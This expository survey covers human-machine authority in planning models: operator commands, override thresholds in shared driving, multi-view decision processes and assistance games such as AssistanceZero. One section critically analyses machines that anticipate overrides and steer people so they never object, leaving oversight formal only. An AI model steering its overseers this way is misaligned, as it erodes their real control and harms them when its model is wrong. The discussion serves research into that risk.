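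Each robot's policy maps its own history of observations and the current command to an action. For example, two robots in a 3 × 3 grid receive the command to meet in the top-left corner. A robot that detects a wall on its left may go up, while one that detects a wall above it may go left. The robots don't need to know each other's exact positions because the planner has already coordinated their policies.

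Wu and colleagues compute a single joint policy that covers all the commands, because robots with a separate joint policy for each command might lose their coordination when the command changed partway through. This requires a model of the operator that gives the probability of each next command, given the current command and the next state. The simplest version assumes that the operator never changes the command. They fit a better model to logs of people using the system, by finding the probabilities that would have led to the highest reward. This model may therefore describe more accurately how people should give commands than how they do. Planning is at least as hard as for an ordinary Dec-POMDP, so they use an approximate algorithm.

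Thirty people tested the system on two standard problems. In the grid problem, meeting in a corner normally earned 1, but sometimes one corner was worth 100. In the other problem, two robots pushed boxes, and an animal was sometimes trapped behind a box. Only the operator could see the valuable corner or the animal. The first five people used policies based on the simple human model, and the rest used policies based on the model fitted to the first group's logs.

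| | Grid: reward | Boxes: reward | Boxes: tests in which the animal was injured |
|---|---|---|---|
| No operator | 24.95 | −11.34 | 87.1% |
| Simple human model | 133.70 | 43.48 | 0.9% |
| Fitted human model | 189.69 | 45.10 | 0.7% |
| Fitted model, a command every 3 steps | 175.28 | 26.31 | 4.2% |
| Fitted model, a command every 7 steps | 154.34 | 11.82 | 35.5% |

Much of the improvement comes from the operator's information rather than their authority. If the robots could have detected the animal themselves, they might have avoided it without any commands. But the commands let people act on things that the designers had left out of the model, which is a good reason to have an operator. Delayed commands also worked reasonably well in the grid, but a seven-step delay would sometimes be too long to avoid an animal.

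The system also checks the operator's choices. After the operator picks a command, the software computes its own recommendation. If the two differ, it prompts the operator to confirm or change their choice, and the operator's answer is final. Wu and colleagues show the recommendation only after the first choice so that it doesn't bias the operator. They observed that the check helped when the problem had restarted without the operator noticing, and that people made more mistakes when they were tired. But the software can't detect the animal either, so it may prompt the operator to reconsider commands that protect the animal.

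### The snowy bridge

Wu and colleagues' robots always obey, but a person may accept a robot's suggestion, refuse it or not notice it. Shekhar and colleagues include these possibilities in the planning problem. Their state includes the state of the task, who has the initiative and how responsive the human is. They argue that earlier multi-agent MDPs typically assume comparable goals and authority.

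In one example, a robot and a human must cross a bridge. If there is snow on it, the human has to drive, even if this is inefficient according to the robot's own model. If the human is losing interest, the best policy may be to wait, ask for confirmation or go ahead alone, depending partly on how each choice would affect the human's later engagement.

This framework appeared in a three-page abstract that leaves the proofs and experiments to a longer version. *From Proposal to Execution* (Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib, 2026) appears to be that version and gives proof sketches and some experiments. A state is now a triple of task state, autonomy level and attention. The agents' actions include proposals, such as "advise the human to cross" or "request authorization to cross". The proposal and the current autonomy level and attention determine which of several procedures applies. When the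 robot gives advice, the human follows it with probability ρ and otherwise does what they would have done without it. When the robot requests authorization, it carries out the proposal if the human accepts, and the human takes over if they refuse. In Basich and colleagues' model, by contrast, a robot whose request is refused stays where it is.

The problem reduces to an ordinary MDP. The current state and joint action determine the procedure, and the procedure determines the probabilities of the next state and the reward. Nothing depends on earlier history, so the process is Markov and a standard algorithm can solve it. As in the kitchen example, the human's response becomes part of the transition probabilities.

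An example with three bridges shows how the human's attention affects whether the robot should advise them or act alone. The human cares little about later rewards and would take the first bridge, which they value at 16.6. The robot on its own would take the third, worth about 120. The second has a large initial penalty but a large later reward, and it is worth 132 if the human drives. If the robot advises the human to take the second bridge and they ignore the advice, they take the first. Advising is therefore worth 132ρ + 16.6(1 − ρ), where ρ is the probability that the human accepts, and this exceeds 120 only if they accept at least 90% of the time. Advice is worth 126 with an attentive human who accepts 95% of the time, but 40 with a distracted one who accepts 20% of the time. The calculation mixes the human's short-sighted valuation with the robot's, but using the robot's discount factor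 for every bridge only lowers the threshold to 89%.

In a simulated grid with three such bridges, the best advice just above the second bridge was to go left when the human's attention was low and to cross when it was high. From the starting position, advising the human was better than staying silent, even though they accepted the advice only 50 to 56% of the time. No people took part, and the acceptance rates came from a formula. Shekhar and colleagues also set the attention level by hand for each test, so the experiments don't show a robot managing its operator's attention over time, which was the most interesting thing promised in the abstract.

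Their claim about earlier models is only partly right. One of the three works they cite for it, Dolgov and Durfee's study of one-way influence, was written with authority relations in mind. Wu and colleagues had already given a human special authority over a Dec-POMDP team. Mahmud and colleagues' model lets a robot's behavior affect its operator's condition, but this is not new either. *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints* (2014) gives the operator's cognitive state its own MDP, and requests for attention are among the events that can change that state.

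The separate layer of rules between a proposal and its execution is newer. Shekhar and colleagues accept that a well-organized MDP could produce the same behavior, but they argue that the layer lets a modeler change assumptions about people's responses to advice in one place, instead of rewriting the transition probabilities for every action. They haven't yet measured how much work this saves. The framework covers one human and one machine, and it assumes that the machine can observe the human's attention, an assumption Costen and colleagues considered unrealistic.

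### Saving the operator's attention

A small version of the bridge problem shows why attention belongs in the plan. A robot must cross a clear bridge and then a snowy one to make a delivery worth 100. If it falls off either, it earns nothing. It can cross alone or ask the operator to drive:

| | Robot alone | Attentive operator | Distracted operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear bridge | 90% | 100% | not needed |
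| Snowy bridge | 40% | 90% | 50% |

The operator is attentive at first. If the robot asks for help at the clear bridge, there is a 50% chance that the operator will be distracted by the time the robot reaches the snowy bridge. If it doesn't ask, the operator stays attentive.

We again work backward from the snowy bridge. The robot should ask there whether or not the operator is distracted, and asking is worth 90 with an attentive operator and 50 with a distracted one. At the clear bridge, asking gets the robot across for certain but leaves an average value of 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 50 = 70. Crossing alone is worth 0.9 × 90 = 81, so the robot should take the 10% risk to keep the operator attentive for the snowy bridge.

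A planner that assumed the operator's attention was constant would make the wrong choice. It would calculate a value of 90 for asking the operator at both bridges and 81 for crossing the first bridge alone, so it would ask twice and actually earn 70. Asking twice is better only if the first request distracts the operator less than 22.5% of the time.

If the robot can't see whether the operator is distracted, the best plan stays the same, because the robot should ask at the snowy bridge whether or not the operator is distracted. This would change if a distracted operator succeeded only 30% of the time. After asking at the clear bridge, a robot that could see the distraction would cross the snowy bridge alone, for an average reward of 65, while one that couldn't would ask again, for an average of 60.

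Rules about authority can also affect how much the team earns. A rule that the human must drive on snow makes no difference here, because the robot would ask for help there anyway. But if the human had to drive across every bridge, the team would earn 70 instead of 81, because the operator would have to attend to the bridge where the robot needed help least.

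## A car that its driver can take over

The driver of a self-driving car can take the wheel without being asked, whereas the robot at the snowy bridge had to ask its operator for help. One problem is that taking over takes effort and may not work at once. Another is that the driver may take over when the car was doing fine. Researchers have built a separate model around each problem. In both models, the driver and the car share a goal, and only the driver has the right to override.

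### Do nothing, override or agree on a handover

*Flip-Team* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) models the driver and the car as players in a game who minimize the same cost. The state records who is in control, and the car can take control only if the driver agrees. When the car has control, an agreed handover always works, but the driver can also try to take over without the car's agreement, which succeeds with probability p. The attempt can fail because the controls respond late or because of how the system decides whose input counts. Because the players share a cost, the game is equivalent to an MMDP.

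Let D be the extra future cost of having the car in control rather than the driver. Let h be the driver's cost of taking over, such as the effort of refocusing on the road, and let a be the car's cost of requesting a handover. Doing nothing costs D. An attempted override that succeeds with probability p has an expected cost of (1 − p)D + h, because the driver makes the effort whether or not it succeeds. An agreed handover costs h + a. A request that the driver ignores costs D + a, so it is never the best option.

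With h = 2, a = 3 and p = 0.5, the best choice changes as D grows:

| D | Do nothing | Override | Agreed handover | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 3.5 | 5 | Do nothing |
| 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 5 | Override |
| 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 5 | Handover |

Overriding is better than doing nothing when pD exceeds h, or D exceeds h/p = 4. A handover is better than overriding when (1 − p)D exceeds a, or D exceeds a/(1 − p) = 6. If overrides worked 80% of the time, these thresholds would be 2.5 and 15, so the driver would step in at lower values of D and would rarely need the car's agreement.

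When the driver is in control, giving control to the car also costs h + a = 5, so it is worthwhile only if the car would save more than 5. If the difference is smaller, whoever is driving should carry on.

### A missing comparison

The main theorem of *Flip-Team* gives these thresholds, but its printed conditions are right only if h/p is at most a/(1 − p). That is, p must be at least h/(h + a), which is 0.4 in the example.

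Suppose p is only 0.25. The thresholds are h/p = 8 and a/(1 − p) = 4, which are in the wrong order. An override costs 0.75D + 2, and either doing nothing or a handover costs less for every value of D. The driver and the car should therefore do nothing until D reaches h + a = 5 and then agree on a handover. Under the printed theorem, the car stays in control only while D is below both thresholds, so the handover happens as soon as D passes 4. At D = 4.5, that handover costs 5, while doing nothing costs 4.5.

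A companion paper, *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, explains the rule in words and makes the opposite error by using h/p alone as the threshold, which is 8 in the example. At D = 7, the team would take a loss of 7 when a handover would bring a loss of 5.

The proof compares overriding with doing nothing and a handover with overriding, but not a handover with doing nothing. That last comparison follows from the other two if overriding is best for some values of D, but otherwise it has to be made separately. The repair is to use the single threshold h + a when p is below h/(h + a).

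### Small gains in simulation

In the lane-keeping simulation, a car travels at 15 meters per second for three seconds and has to return to the middle of its lane. The driver corrects errors more aggressively than the car does, but at a higher cost per step. All costs grow with the square of the car's deviation, so Banik and Hovakimyan can solve the problem with a short calculation at each step. This also means that taking over has zero cost when the car is perfectly centered.

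The policies are compared by their worst-case cost over all starting positions of a given size. The cost is 270.2 if the car always drives, 222.5 if the driver always does, 230.2 if control changes at fixed intervals, and 219.8 under the new Flip-Team policy when the car starts in control. Flip-Team therefore reduces the cost by almost 19% compared with the car alone but by only about 1% compared with the driver alone, so most of the gain over the car comes from letting the driver, the better controller, drive.

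The simulation also doesn't test overriding. It sets p to 0.6, while h/(h + a) is about 0.67, so an override is never the best choice and control should change only by agreement. In this range, the printed conditions call for a handover too early. The error probably has little effect on the totals, because the driver's advantage at the start is far larger than either threshold.

Overrides do occur in a simpler simulation with one variable. Each step removes 9% of the error if the human is in control and 6% if the machine is. Overriding becomes worthwhile once p reaches about 0.68, and when p is 0.9 it is the best choice in 32 of 40 steps.

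The companion paper tests the method on a simulated drone that descends to a target altitude. The total cost was 40.5 with the new policy, 43.2 with the human always in control and 45.6 with the machine always in control. Switching to the human whenever the error exceeded a fixed limit had the highest cost, 55.3, which suggests that switching based on performance alone can be worse than never switching. The new policy reduced the cost by 6% and 11% relative to the two fixed policies, although the paper's conclusion reports 35% and 47%. Under the reported policy, the human also overrides the machine early in the descent, when p is 0.3, even though the paper's threshold does not allow this below 0.6.

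The papers define p differently. In *Flip-Team*, it is the chance that an attempt succeeds. In the companion paper, it is the human's readiness to override. *Flip Co-op*, an earlier version (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2025), suggests that it reflects a mismatch between the two parties' goals and would equal 1 if they agreed completely. The equations are the same in all three, but they fit the first meaning best. Counting h in full makes sense for a driver who tries to take over and fails, because the driver has still made the effort, but not for one who never reaches for the wheel. If the model counted h only for takeovers that happen, the cost of an override would be (1 − p)D + ph, which is less than D whenever D exceeds h, whatever the value of p. The conclusion that a hesitant operator should leave the machine in control for longer therefore depends on counting h for takeovers that don't happen.

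*Flip Co-op* also has a version in which the two parties' goals partly differ. They can disagree about the cost of switching, but when the human is in control they must still agree on D, how much better one of them would be at driving. *Shared Autonomy*, a more recent demonstration by Banik and Hovakimyan, reports preliminary results for a version that learns the costs from data, with applications such as turn-taking in conversation. None of this work has yet involved real drivers.

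### A driver who overestimates the risk

In these models the driver never misjudges D. *Multi-View Decision Processes* (Dimitrakakis, Parkes and colleagues, 2017) asks what a car should do if its driver takes over for bad reasons. Its model has one reward function but two sets of transition probabilities, P₁ for the car and P₂ for the driver, and assumes that P₁ is correct. The driver wants the same outcome as the car but may misjudge how likely each action is to bring it about.

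The main application is the intervention game. The driver can let the car act or replace its action with any other, and each override subtracts a penalty c from the reward. Without this penalty, the driver would lose nothing by driving all the time.

Suppose a car can drive in one of three lanes. The slow lane gives a reward of 2 with no chance of an accident, the middle lane gives 6 with a 1% chance, and the fast lane gives 10 with a 2% chance. An accident subtracts 100, so the lanes have expected values of 2, 5 and 8. The driver believes accidents are five times as likely as they are, and so values the lanes at 2, 1 and 0. Overriding the car subtracts 1.5.

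If the car takes the fast lane, the driver moves it to the slow lane, because 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 is better than the 0 they expect from staying. The team earns 0.5. If the car takes the middle lane, the driver thinks this is a mistake but expects 1 from it, so they leave the car alone and the team earns 5. A car that ignores the driver's beliefs does worse than no automation, since a driver who drove in the slow lane would earn 2.

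The driver has the right to override the car, but the car has another kind of authority because it is the leader, and the driver plays a best response to it according to P₂. Dimitrakakis and colleagues think of this response as the point a driver would reach after adapting to the car, and don't claim that people calculate it.

Commitment also makes it useful for the car to randomize. Suppose it takes the fast lane with probability q and the middle lane otherwise. If the driver must decide whether to override without seeing which lane the car has picked, they expect 1 − q from leaving it alone, and will do so as long as q is below 0.5. With q just under 0.5, the team earns almost 6.5. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* gives a similar example, in which the leader does best exactly where the follower is indifferent, and points out that a leader whose policy the follower can't observe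 isn't a leader. Randomizing also fails if the driver sees the chosen lane first, because they will override every time it is the fast one, and the team's average falls to 2.75.

### Planning around the driver's beliefs

Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove a limit on what the car can lose by wrongly assuming that the driver shares its model. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the discount factor is γ, the loss compared with the best joint policy is at most

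2γ × ‖P₁ − P₂‖ / (1 − γ)²

Here ‖P₁ − P₂‖ is the largest disagreement between the models in any situation, measured by adding up the differences in probability over all possible next states. A NIPS referee who reviewed *Multi-View Decision Processes* (2017) found it hard to tell whether the paper's bounds are non-trivial. This one is usually trivial at the discount factor of 0.95 used in the experiments. It limits the loss to 760 times the disagreement, but no policy can earn more than 20 in total, so the bound is informative only if the disagreement is below about 0.026. For an action with two possible outcomes, the models' probabilities for each outcome would have to differ by less than 1.3 percentage points.

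A more refined bound depends on how far the driver's response departs from the one that best serves the car's objective, and on how strongly the driver's actions affect what happens next. A driver's strange beliefs do little harm if they still lead to the right action, or if the action has little effect.

Finding the car's best policy is NP-hard, so no algorithm can solve every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. The proof builds on earlier work showing that it is NP-hard to find the best policy to commit to in a stochastic game. It rewrites any two-player game of this kind, including games between players with different goals, as a problem with one reward function and two models of the world. This works because different beliefs can have the same effect as different goals. If the driver expects a maneuver to end in a crash and the car's model predicts that it won't, the driver and the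 car rank the maneuver as differently as two players with opposing goals might.

The problem also stops being Markov in the original state. The driver's decision to accept the fast lane now may depend on whether the car has committed to leaving it before the next junction. The car's current position is no longer enough to predict the driver's choice, and the best policy may depend on how the car got there.

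Dimitrakakis and colleagues therefore use an approximate form of backward induction. The algorithm starts from the last step. For each possible response by the driver, it solves a linear program to find the probabilities over the car's actions that give the highest expected value under P₁, while ensuring that this response is the driver's best under P₂. It then keeps the best result and moves back one step, carrying along both the car's expected value and the driver's.

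In the three-lane example, the program for "leave the car alone" gives q = 0.5 and a value of 6.5, if the driver accepts a tie. The program for "move to the slow lane" gives a value of 0.5, so the algorithm chooses the first. Over many steps, the algorithm can miss better policies because it never commits the car to a later action that helps only by changing what the driver does earlier. The referee who questions the bounds also lists the method's limits, and another referee complains that the method doesn't guarantee how close it comes to the best policy.

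The researchers tested it in two simulations of 100 steps. In the first, a driver overestimated the chance of accidents on a multilane highway by a factor of up to 50. In the second, a human and a machine shared control of one figure on a 5 × 5 grid, where it had to collect food and keep a shelter from collapsing. The human overestimated how often moves, especially diagonal ones, went wrong.

In both simulations, machines that planned around the human's beliefs did much better than a machine that assumed the human's model was correct, and better than a human in full control. Randomizing helped slightly. When the penalty for overriding was small, the machine that assumed the human's model was correct did worse than the human alone, as in the three-lane example. As the penalty grew, the results approached those of a team in which both had the correct model. But in the highway test, the same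 setting also changed the penalty for driving slowly, so the two effects are hard to separate.

The machine in these tests had an exact model of the human's beliefs. An earlier version of the paper, *Multi-view Sequential Games* (Dimitrakakis, Jarboui and colleagues, 2017), reports that a machine can be useful even if its model of the human is inaccurate.

### A passenger who will be tempted

A person can also override a machine against their own wishes. Çelikok, Oliehoek and Kaski (2022), in *Best-Response Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Bayes-adaptive POMDPs for Centaurs*, imagine a passenger who wants to eat healthily and asks a car to drive them to the nearest vegan restaurant. The shortest route passes a doughnut shop. The passenger expects to resist the temptation, but when the shop is close they will take control and stop, and later regret it.

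In the model, this happens because the passenger discounts hyperbolically, dividing the value of a reward t steps away by 1 + kt, where k measures impatience. Suppose k is 1, a doughnut is worth 10 and a vegan meal two steps further on is worth 15. Five steps from the doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth 10/6 ≈ 1.7 to the passenger and the meal 15/8 ≈ 1.9, so they prefer the meal. One step from the shop, the values are 5 and 3.75, so they prefer the doughnut. With ordinary discounting by a constant factor per step, the preference would never reverse.

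The car proposes an action at each step, whereas the leader in the earlier model announces a policy. The passenger sees the proposed action and either allows it or takes a penalty to override it. The passenger assumes that from the next step on, the car will do what they would have done, so they override only if the proposed action looks worse than their own choice by more than the penalty.

The car can make use of this by turning off early and taking a detour that avoids the shop. The detour adds two steps, and at that point the passenger may not think that saving two steps is worth the trouble of taking over. What works depends on the cost of overriding:

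| Cost of overriding | What happens with an impatient passenger |
|---|---|
| 0.2 or less | The passenger takes over and stops for a doughnut |
| 0.21 to 0.4 | The car takes the detour and reaches the restaurant |
| 0.4 or more | The car takes the shortest route and the passenger doesn't interfere |

The car isn't told how impatient the passenger is or how much they mind taking over. In the simulations, it tried the shortest route in the first few episodes. In the middle case, the passenger overrode the car, which then updated its beliefs about them by Bayes' rule and switched to the detour.

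Allowing for a person's later behavior can also improve plain advice. Recommending the strongest move in chess relies on the player to follow it up correctly. *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions* (2026) shows that a program that can intervene only once should recommend the move with the best prospects given how the player will continue. For example, a move that wins 90% of the time for a master but 40% for this player is worse advice than one that wins 60% for this player. The advantage shrank when the program could intervene more often.

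### The steering objection

The driver in the middle lane and the passenger on the detour can both override the machine, and in the model overriding always works. But the machine predicts when they would override and chooses its actions so that they don't. The objection is that formal authority means little if a machine can influence the outcome in this way.

*Leading Across the Spectrum of Human-AI Relationships* (2026) describes a similar pattern in organizations and calls it the Minotaur. One of its examples is a hospital where software sets the default order of patients, and clinicians have a limited ability to override it. Managers may believe that human oversight is strong even though people have become minor participants. *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams* (2024) likewise concludes that AI can influence people without reducing their formal control.

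Common tests of human control don't detect this problem. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) requires that human choices actually affect the outcome. If a physician disputes a diagnosis, for example, the system has to accept the correction and act on it. The three-lane car passes this test because it obeys every override, but it influences the driver earlier, when it selects which situations the driver will face.

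Defenders of the steering can reply that it serves a reward that both parties share. The driver wants to arrive quickly and safely, and the car in the middle lane achieves this better than the driver would alone. The passenger asked for help with their diet. Çelikok and colleagues insist that the machine must never remove an option, and a person who decides to override everything can do so. There is also no neutral alternative, since even a car that takes no account of its driver affects what they do. In the example, such a car leaves them with a reward of 0.5 instead of 5.

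This reply depends on the car's model being right. Suppose the driver's estimates are correct and the car's are too low by a factor of five. The lanes are then really worth 2, 1 and 0, but the car and the driver behave exactly as before:

| | Car right, driver wrong | Driver right, car wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Driver drives alone | 2 | 2 |
| Car takes the fast lane and the driver overrides | 0.5 | 0.5 |
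| Car takes the middle lane to avoid an override | 5 | 1 |
| Overriding costs 2.5, so the driver tolerates the fast lane | 8 | 0 |

The shared reward doesn't protect the driver in the second column. The steering works because objecting is a nuisance, whether or not the objection is sound. The driver would override any decision that hurt them more than overriding does, which limits the damage from each one. But a driver who expects the car to behave from the next step on can accept a small loss repeatedly. Twenty decisions that each lose them 1 would add up to a loss of 20 without ever giving them a reason to take over.

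The last row also shows a risk for designers. Dimitrakakis and colleagues found that making the machine harder to override improves the results in simulations where the machine is right. A designer who relied on those simulations might add a confirmation screen or a stiffer steering wheel, which would increase the harm when the machine is wrong.

In the food and shelter game, Çelikok and colleagues first gave the machine a correct model and the human a wrong one. Their method, in which the machine learns about the human, did better than both the human alone and a machine that ignored the human. They then swapped the models. The machine that ignored the human did very badly because the human kept overriding it, but the machine that learned about the human soon performed about as well as the human would have alone.

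This is encouraging, but the settings favored correction. The human's penalty for overriding was only 0.05, so they objected to almost any serious mistake. The machine's penalty for being overridden was 0.2, which gave it a strong incentive to avoid overrides. If the human's penalty had been large, the machine could have kept more of its mistakes. The machine also learned only what the human would permit, and its own model of the task stayed the same.

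Overrides can't show who is right in the three-lane example, because the driver objects to the fast lane and tolerates the middle one in both columns. But the car can allow for being wrong by assigning a probability w to its own estimates and 1 − w to the driver's. The middle lane is then worth 5w + 1(1 − w) = 1 + 4w, compared with 2 for the slow lane, so the car should stay in the slow lane if w is below 25%. A machine that is unsure of the human's goal has a similar reason to let the human stop it.

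Steering also works only if people override when the model predicts they will, and real people may not. *MILE* (2025) notes that a person often has to step in before seeing what a robot will do, so they compare the action they would take with the one they expect from the robot. *Q-OIL* (2026) analyzed real interventions and found that people step in when the robot's progress seems slow, and that their corrections are imperfect. This is a problem for the car with the tempted passenger, because a detour looks like slow progress and may itself prompt an override.

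A car could instead try to change the driver's mind, which would leave them better informed as well as formally in charge. But this can take too long. Çelikok and colleagues describe a rover that looks for good rocks with a sensor that works well at a distance. The human thinks the sensor is poor and wants to drive up to every rock. Suppose the machine's model puts the sensor's accuracy at 95%, while the human puts it at 55%. One good reading raises the machine's probability that a rock is good from 50% to 95%, but the human's only to 55%. It would take 15 good readings in a row to bring the human to 95%, which might save no time over driving to the rock. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* adds that explanations and confidence scores haven't reliably improved the joint performance of people and machines, so showing the driver the car's accident estimates may not help much either.

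## A building task whose goal only the human knows

The self-driving cars had a reward function from the start and only had to predict when the human would interfere. In an assistance game, the machine doesn't know the goal and has to work it out from the human's behavior while it helps. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets up such a game in a simplified version of the block-building video game Minecraft.

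A person builds a house from a blueprint that they see as a transparent overlay. An assistant moves around the same site and can also place and break blocks, but it can't see the blueprint or talk with the person. The site has 11 × 10 × 10 positions, each of which is empty or holds one of nine kinds of block. The team earns 1 for an action that brings the site one step closer to the blueprint and loses 1 for an action that takes it one step further away. There are over 10^400 possible goals, while earlier experiments with assistance games had fewer than 20.

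The assistant can still do useful work early on. Almost every house needs a foundation, so the assistant can start digging once the person has marked the outline. It can finish a roof only after seeing how the person began it, and it needs much more specific information to add decorations.

### A reward that only one player can read

An assistance game has the tuple ⟨S, A_H, A_R, P, Θ, R, P₀, γ⟩. S, P and the discount factor γ are the same as in an MDP, and A_H and A_R are the actions of the human and the machine. The new parts concern the goal:

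- Θ is the set of possible goals. In Minecraft, each goal θ is a complete house.
- R(s, a_H, a_R; θ) is a common reward that depends on the goal as well as on the state and actions.
- P₀ gives the probability of each combination of starting state and goal.

Both players know P₀, and both see the state and each other's actions. Only the human sees θ.

This gives the human authority over the goal without a rule requiring the assistant to obey. Suppose the assistant assigns a 70% probability to the house having a tower. Placing a tower block then has an expected reward of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, so the assistant places one, and the person breaks it. If people break such a block 5% of the time when they want a tower and 90% of the time when they don't, Bayes' rule lowers the probability of a tower to about 11%. Placing another tower block now has an expected reward of about −0.77, so the assistant should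 stop. The assistant has no goal of its own to weigh against the person's, because its only reward is the one that θ defines.

The correction affects the assistant only as evidence of what the human wants. An assistant that started out certain that the human wanted the tower would therefore put the block back every time, like the guide in the maze that was certain where its partner was heading. Uncertainty about what the human wants also explains why a machine may let a human switch it off in the off-switch game.

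### From hidden goals to teaching

The idea predates its name. Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Computational Decision Theory for Interactive Assistants*, introduced the hidden-goal MDP, in which an assistant watches a person whose goal it can't see. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014) developed it further in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*. They treat the person as a fixed policy π(a | s, g), which gives the probability of each action a in state s when the goal is g. The person doesn't have to act well, but the assistant has to know or learn this policy.

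As in the kitchen, a fixed human policy makes the person part of the environment, but the hidden goal makes the assistant's problem a POMDP instead of an MDP. The full state is the pair (s, g), where g is the goal and stays fixed throughout the task. The assistant sees s but not g, and every human action is an observation that gives the assistant information about g.

Planning in this POMDP is still hard in the worst case. Fern and colleagues prove that it is PSPACE-complete, even if the environment contains no chance. It is therefore as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. But their proof uses people whose actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help, while most people reveal much more when they walk toward a door or open a folder.

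If the person can harmlessly ignore any offer the assistant makes, a simple rule works well. The assistant tracks the goals that fit everything the person has done, and makes the offer that suits the largest share of them. Every rejected offer removes at least half of the remaining probability, so with 1,024 equally likely goals the person will reject at most ten offers. With 10^400 possible houses, however, the limit is about 1,300 rejections, more than twice the number of positions that a house can fill. Misplaced blocks also do some harm, because somebody has to remove them.

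Twelve graduate students tested assistants of this kind in two small games. In one, they walked through a grid of rooms while the assistant opened doors. With the better version of the assistant, they needed 339 actions in total, compared with 750 for an optimal player without help. In the other, a cooking game, the number fell from 3,188 to 1,175.

This model treats the person as part of the environment, so it can't represent a person who teaches. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) made the human a second player. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from behavior, assuming that the behavior is optimal or nearly so. But a person who knows that a robot is watching can often do better by giving up some reward to make their goal clearer.

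In one example, a paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ. The person makes two items in any mix, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49. A person who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would learn only that θ is below 0.5, and would make 90 staples, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot infers that the two are equally valuable and makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person has given up 0.02 to gain 4.1. Making one of each gives a higher total value whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92, or roughly 0.45 and 0.55.

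With two decision makers, the game is again a Dec-POMDP, but an unusually easy one, because the only private information is θ, which the human sees once, at the start. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a coordinator who sees only what both players see and gives the human an instruction for every possible θ. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with only |S| × |Θ| hidden states, and the robot needs to remember only its current belief about θ.

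With ten goals and ten human actions, there are 10^10 possible instructions at every step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor by using the fact that the human has full information. The method also works for humans who aren't perfectly rational. But a joint plan is useful only if both players follow it, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concede that nobody can program a person to do that.

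### How AssistanceZero chooses a block

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore go back to a fixed human policy and look for the assistant's best response to it. They first tried PPO, a standard form of reinforcement learning. It easily learned to build a house when it could see the blueprint, but without the blueprint it learned to do almost nothing. The reward is noisy because part of it depends on the human's actions and because even a sensible guess about the next block is sometimes wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in this noise is that placing blocks tends to lose reward.

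The table shows the results of simulated games with new houses. A program trained to imitate people played the human.

| Assistant | House completed | Human's place and break actions | House built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
| Best version of PPO | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

AssistanceZero extends AlphaZero, a program that learned to play Go and chess at a superhuman level by searching through possible continuations. AlphaZero can search because it knows what each move leads to. The Minecraft assistant doesn't, because the next state depends on what the human does and the reward depends on the hidden blueprint. Its neural network reads the history of the game so far and produces four outputs that make a search possible:

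- The policy output gives a probability for each of the assistant's actions, which guides the search toward promising ones.
- The value output estimates the future reward.
- The goal output gives, for every position on the site, the probability of each kind of block in the finished house.
- The human-action output gives the probability of each action that the human might take next.

The goal output makes the 10^400 possible houses manageable by giving probabilities for each position instead of for each whole house. It consists of 1,100 × 10 = 11,000 numbers, one for each kind of block (or none) at each position. These are enough to estimate the reward for placing a block, because the reward counts each position separately. If the network gives an 80% probability that the goal has brick at a certain position, the expected reward for placing brick there is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

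The search then simulates the future many times from the current history h. In each simulation, it picks the assistant action a with the highest value of

Q(h, a) + c × π(a | h) × √N(h) / (1 + N(h, a))

Q is the action's average value in earlier simulations, and π is its probability under the policy output. N(h) is the number of earlier choices made at this point, and N(h, a) is the number of those that were a. The constant c determines how much the search explores. Suppose c is 1 and N(h) is 16. A wall block with Q = 0.5 and π = 0.5, tried nine times, scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 4/10 = 0.7. A roof block with Q = 0.4 and π = 0.3, tried twice, scores 0.4 + 0.3 × 4/3 = 0.8, so the search tries the roof block next.

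The program draws a human action from the network's fourth output, works out the new state and uses the goal output to estimate the reward. It repeats this until it reaches a history that it hasn't simulated before. It then runs the network on that history and passes the estimated value back to all the earlier steps. The assistant favors the actions that the search tried most often. Since every simulated human action also changes the goal output, the search can take into account that waiting a moment may reveal more about the house.

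During training, the assistant plays many games with the human model, and the training program adjusts each output separately. It moves the policy output toward the search's choices, the value output toward the rewards that followed, the goal output toward the actual blueprint, and the human-action output toward what the human model did. An additional term keeps the goal predictions from changing too quickly, because otherwise the network overfits to the most recent houses. The network therefore learns to predict the house separately from learning to act on that prediction, whereas PPO has to learn both from one noisy reward.

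Once the network was trained, the assistant did just as well using the policy output alone, without the search. But in a smaller test, a version without memory contributed nothing to the house, as one would expect if the assistant's success depends on inferring the goal from what the person has done.

### Eight stand-ins for a human builder

All of this requires a model of the human. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded 18 games in which five people built houses. In half of the games, an experienced player acted as assistant. They then compared eight human models, and the table shows four of them. The prediction error is the cross-entropy between the model and the actions of people building alone, and lower is better.

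| Human model | Prediction error | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward maximizer trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward maximizer trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation of people | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation combined with search | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The reward maximizers build far better than people do and predict them badly. The pure imitator predicts individual actions best, but its small errors add up and it falls behind in building. The fourth model, which uses a method called piKL, searches for good actions but favors those to which the imitator assigns high probability. It predicts people almost as well as the imitator does and builds nearly as fast as they do.

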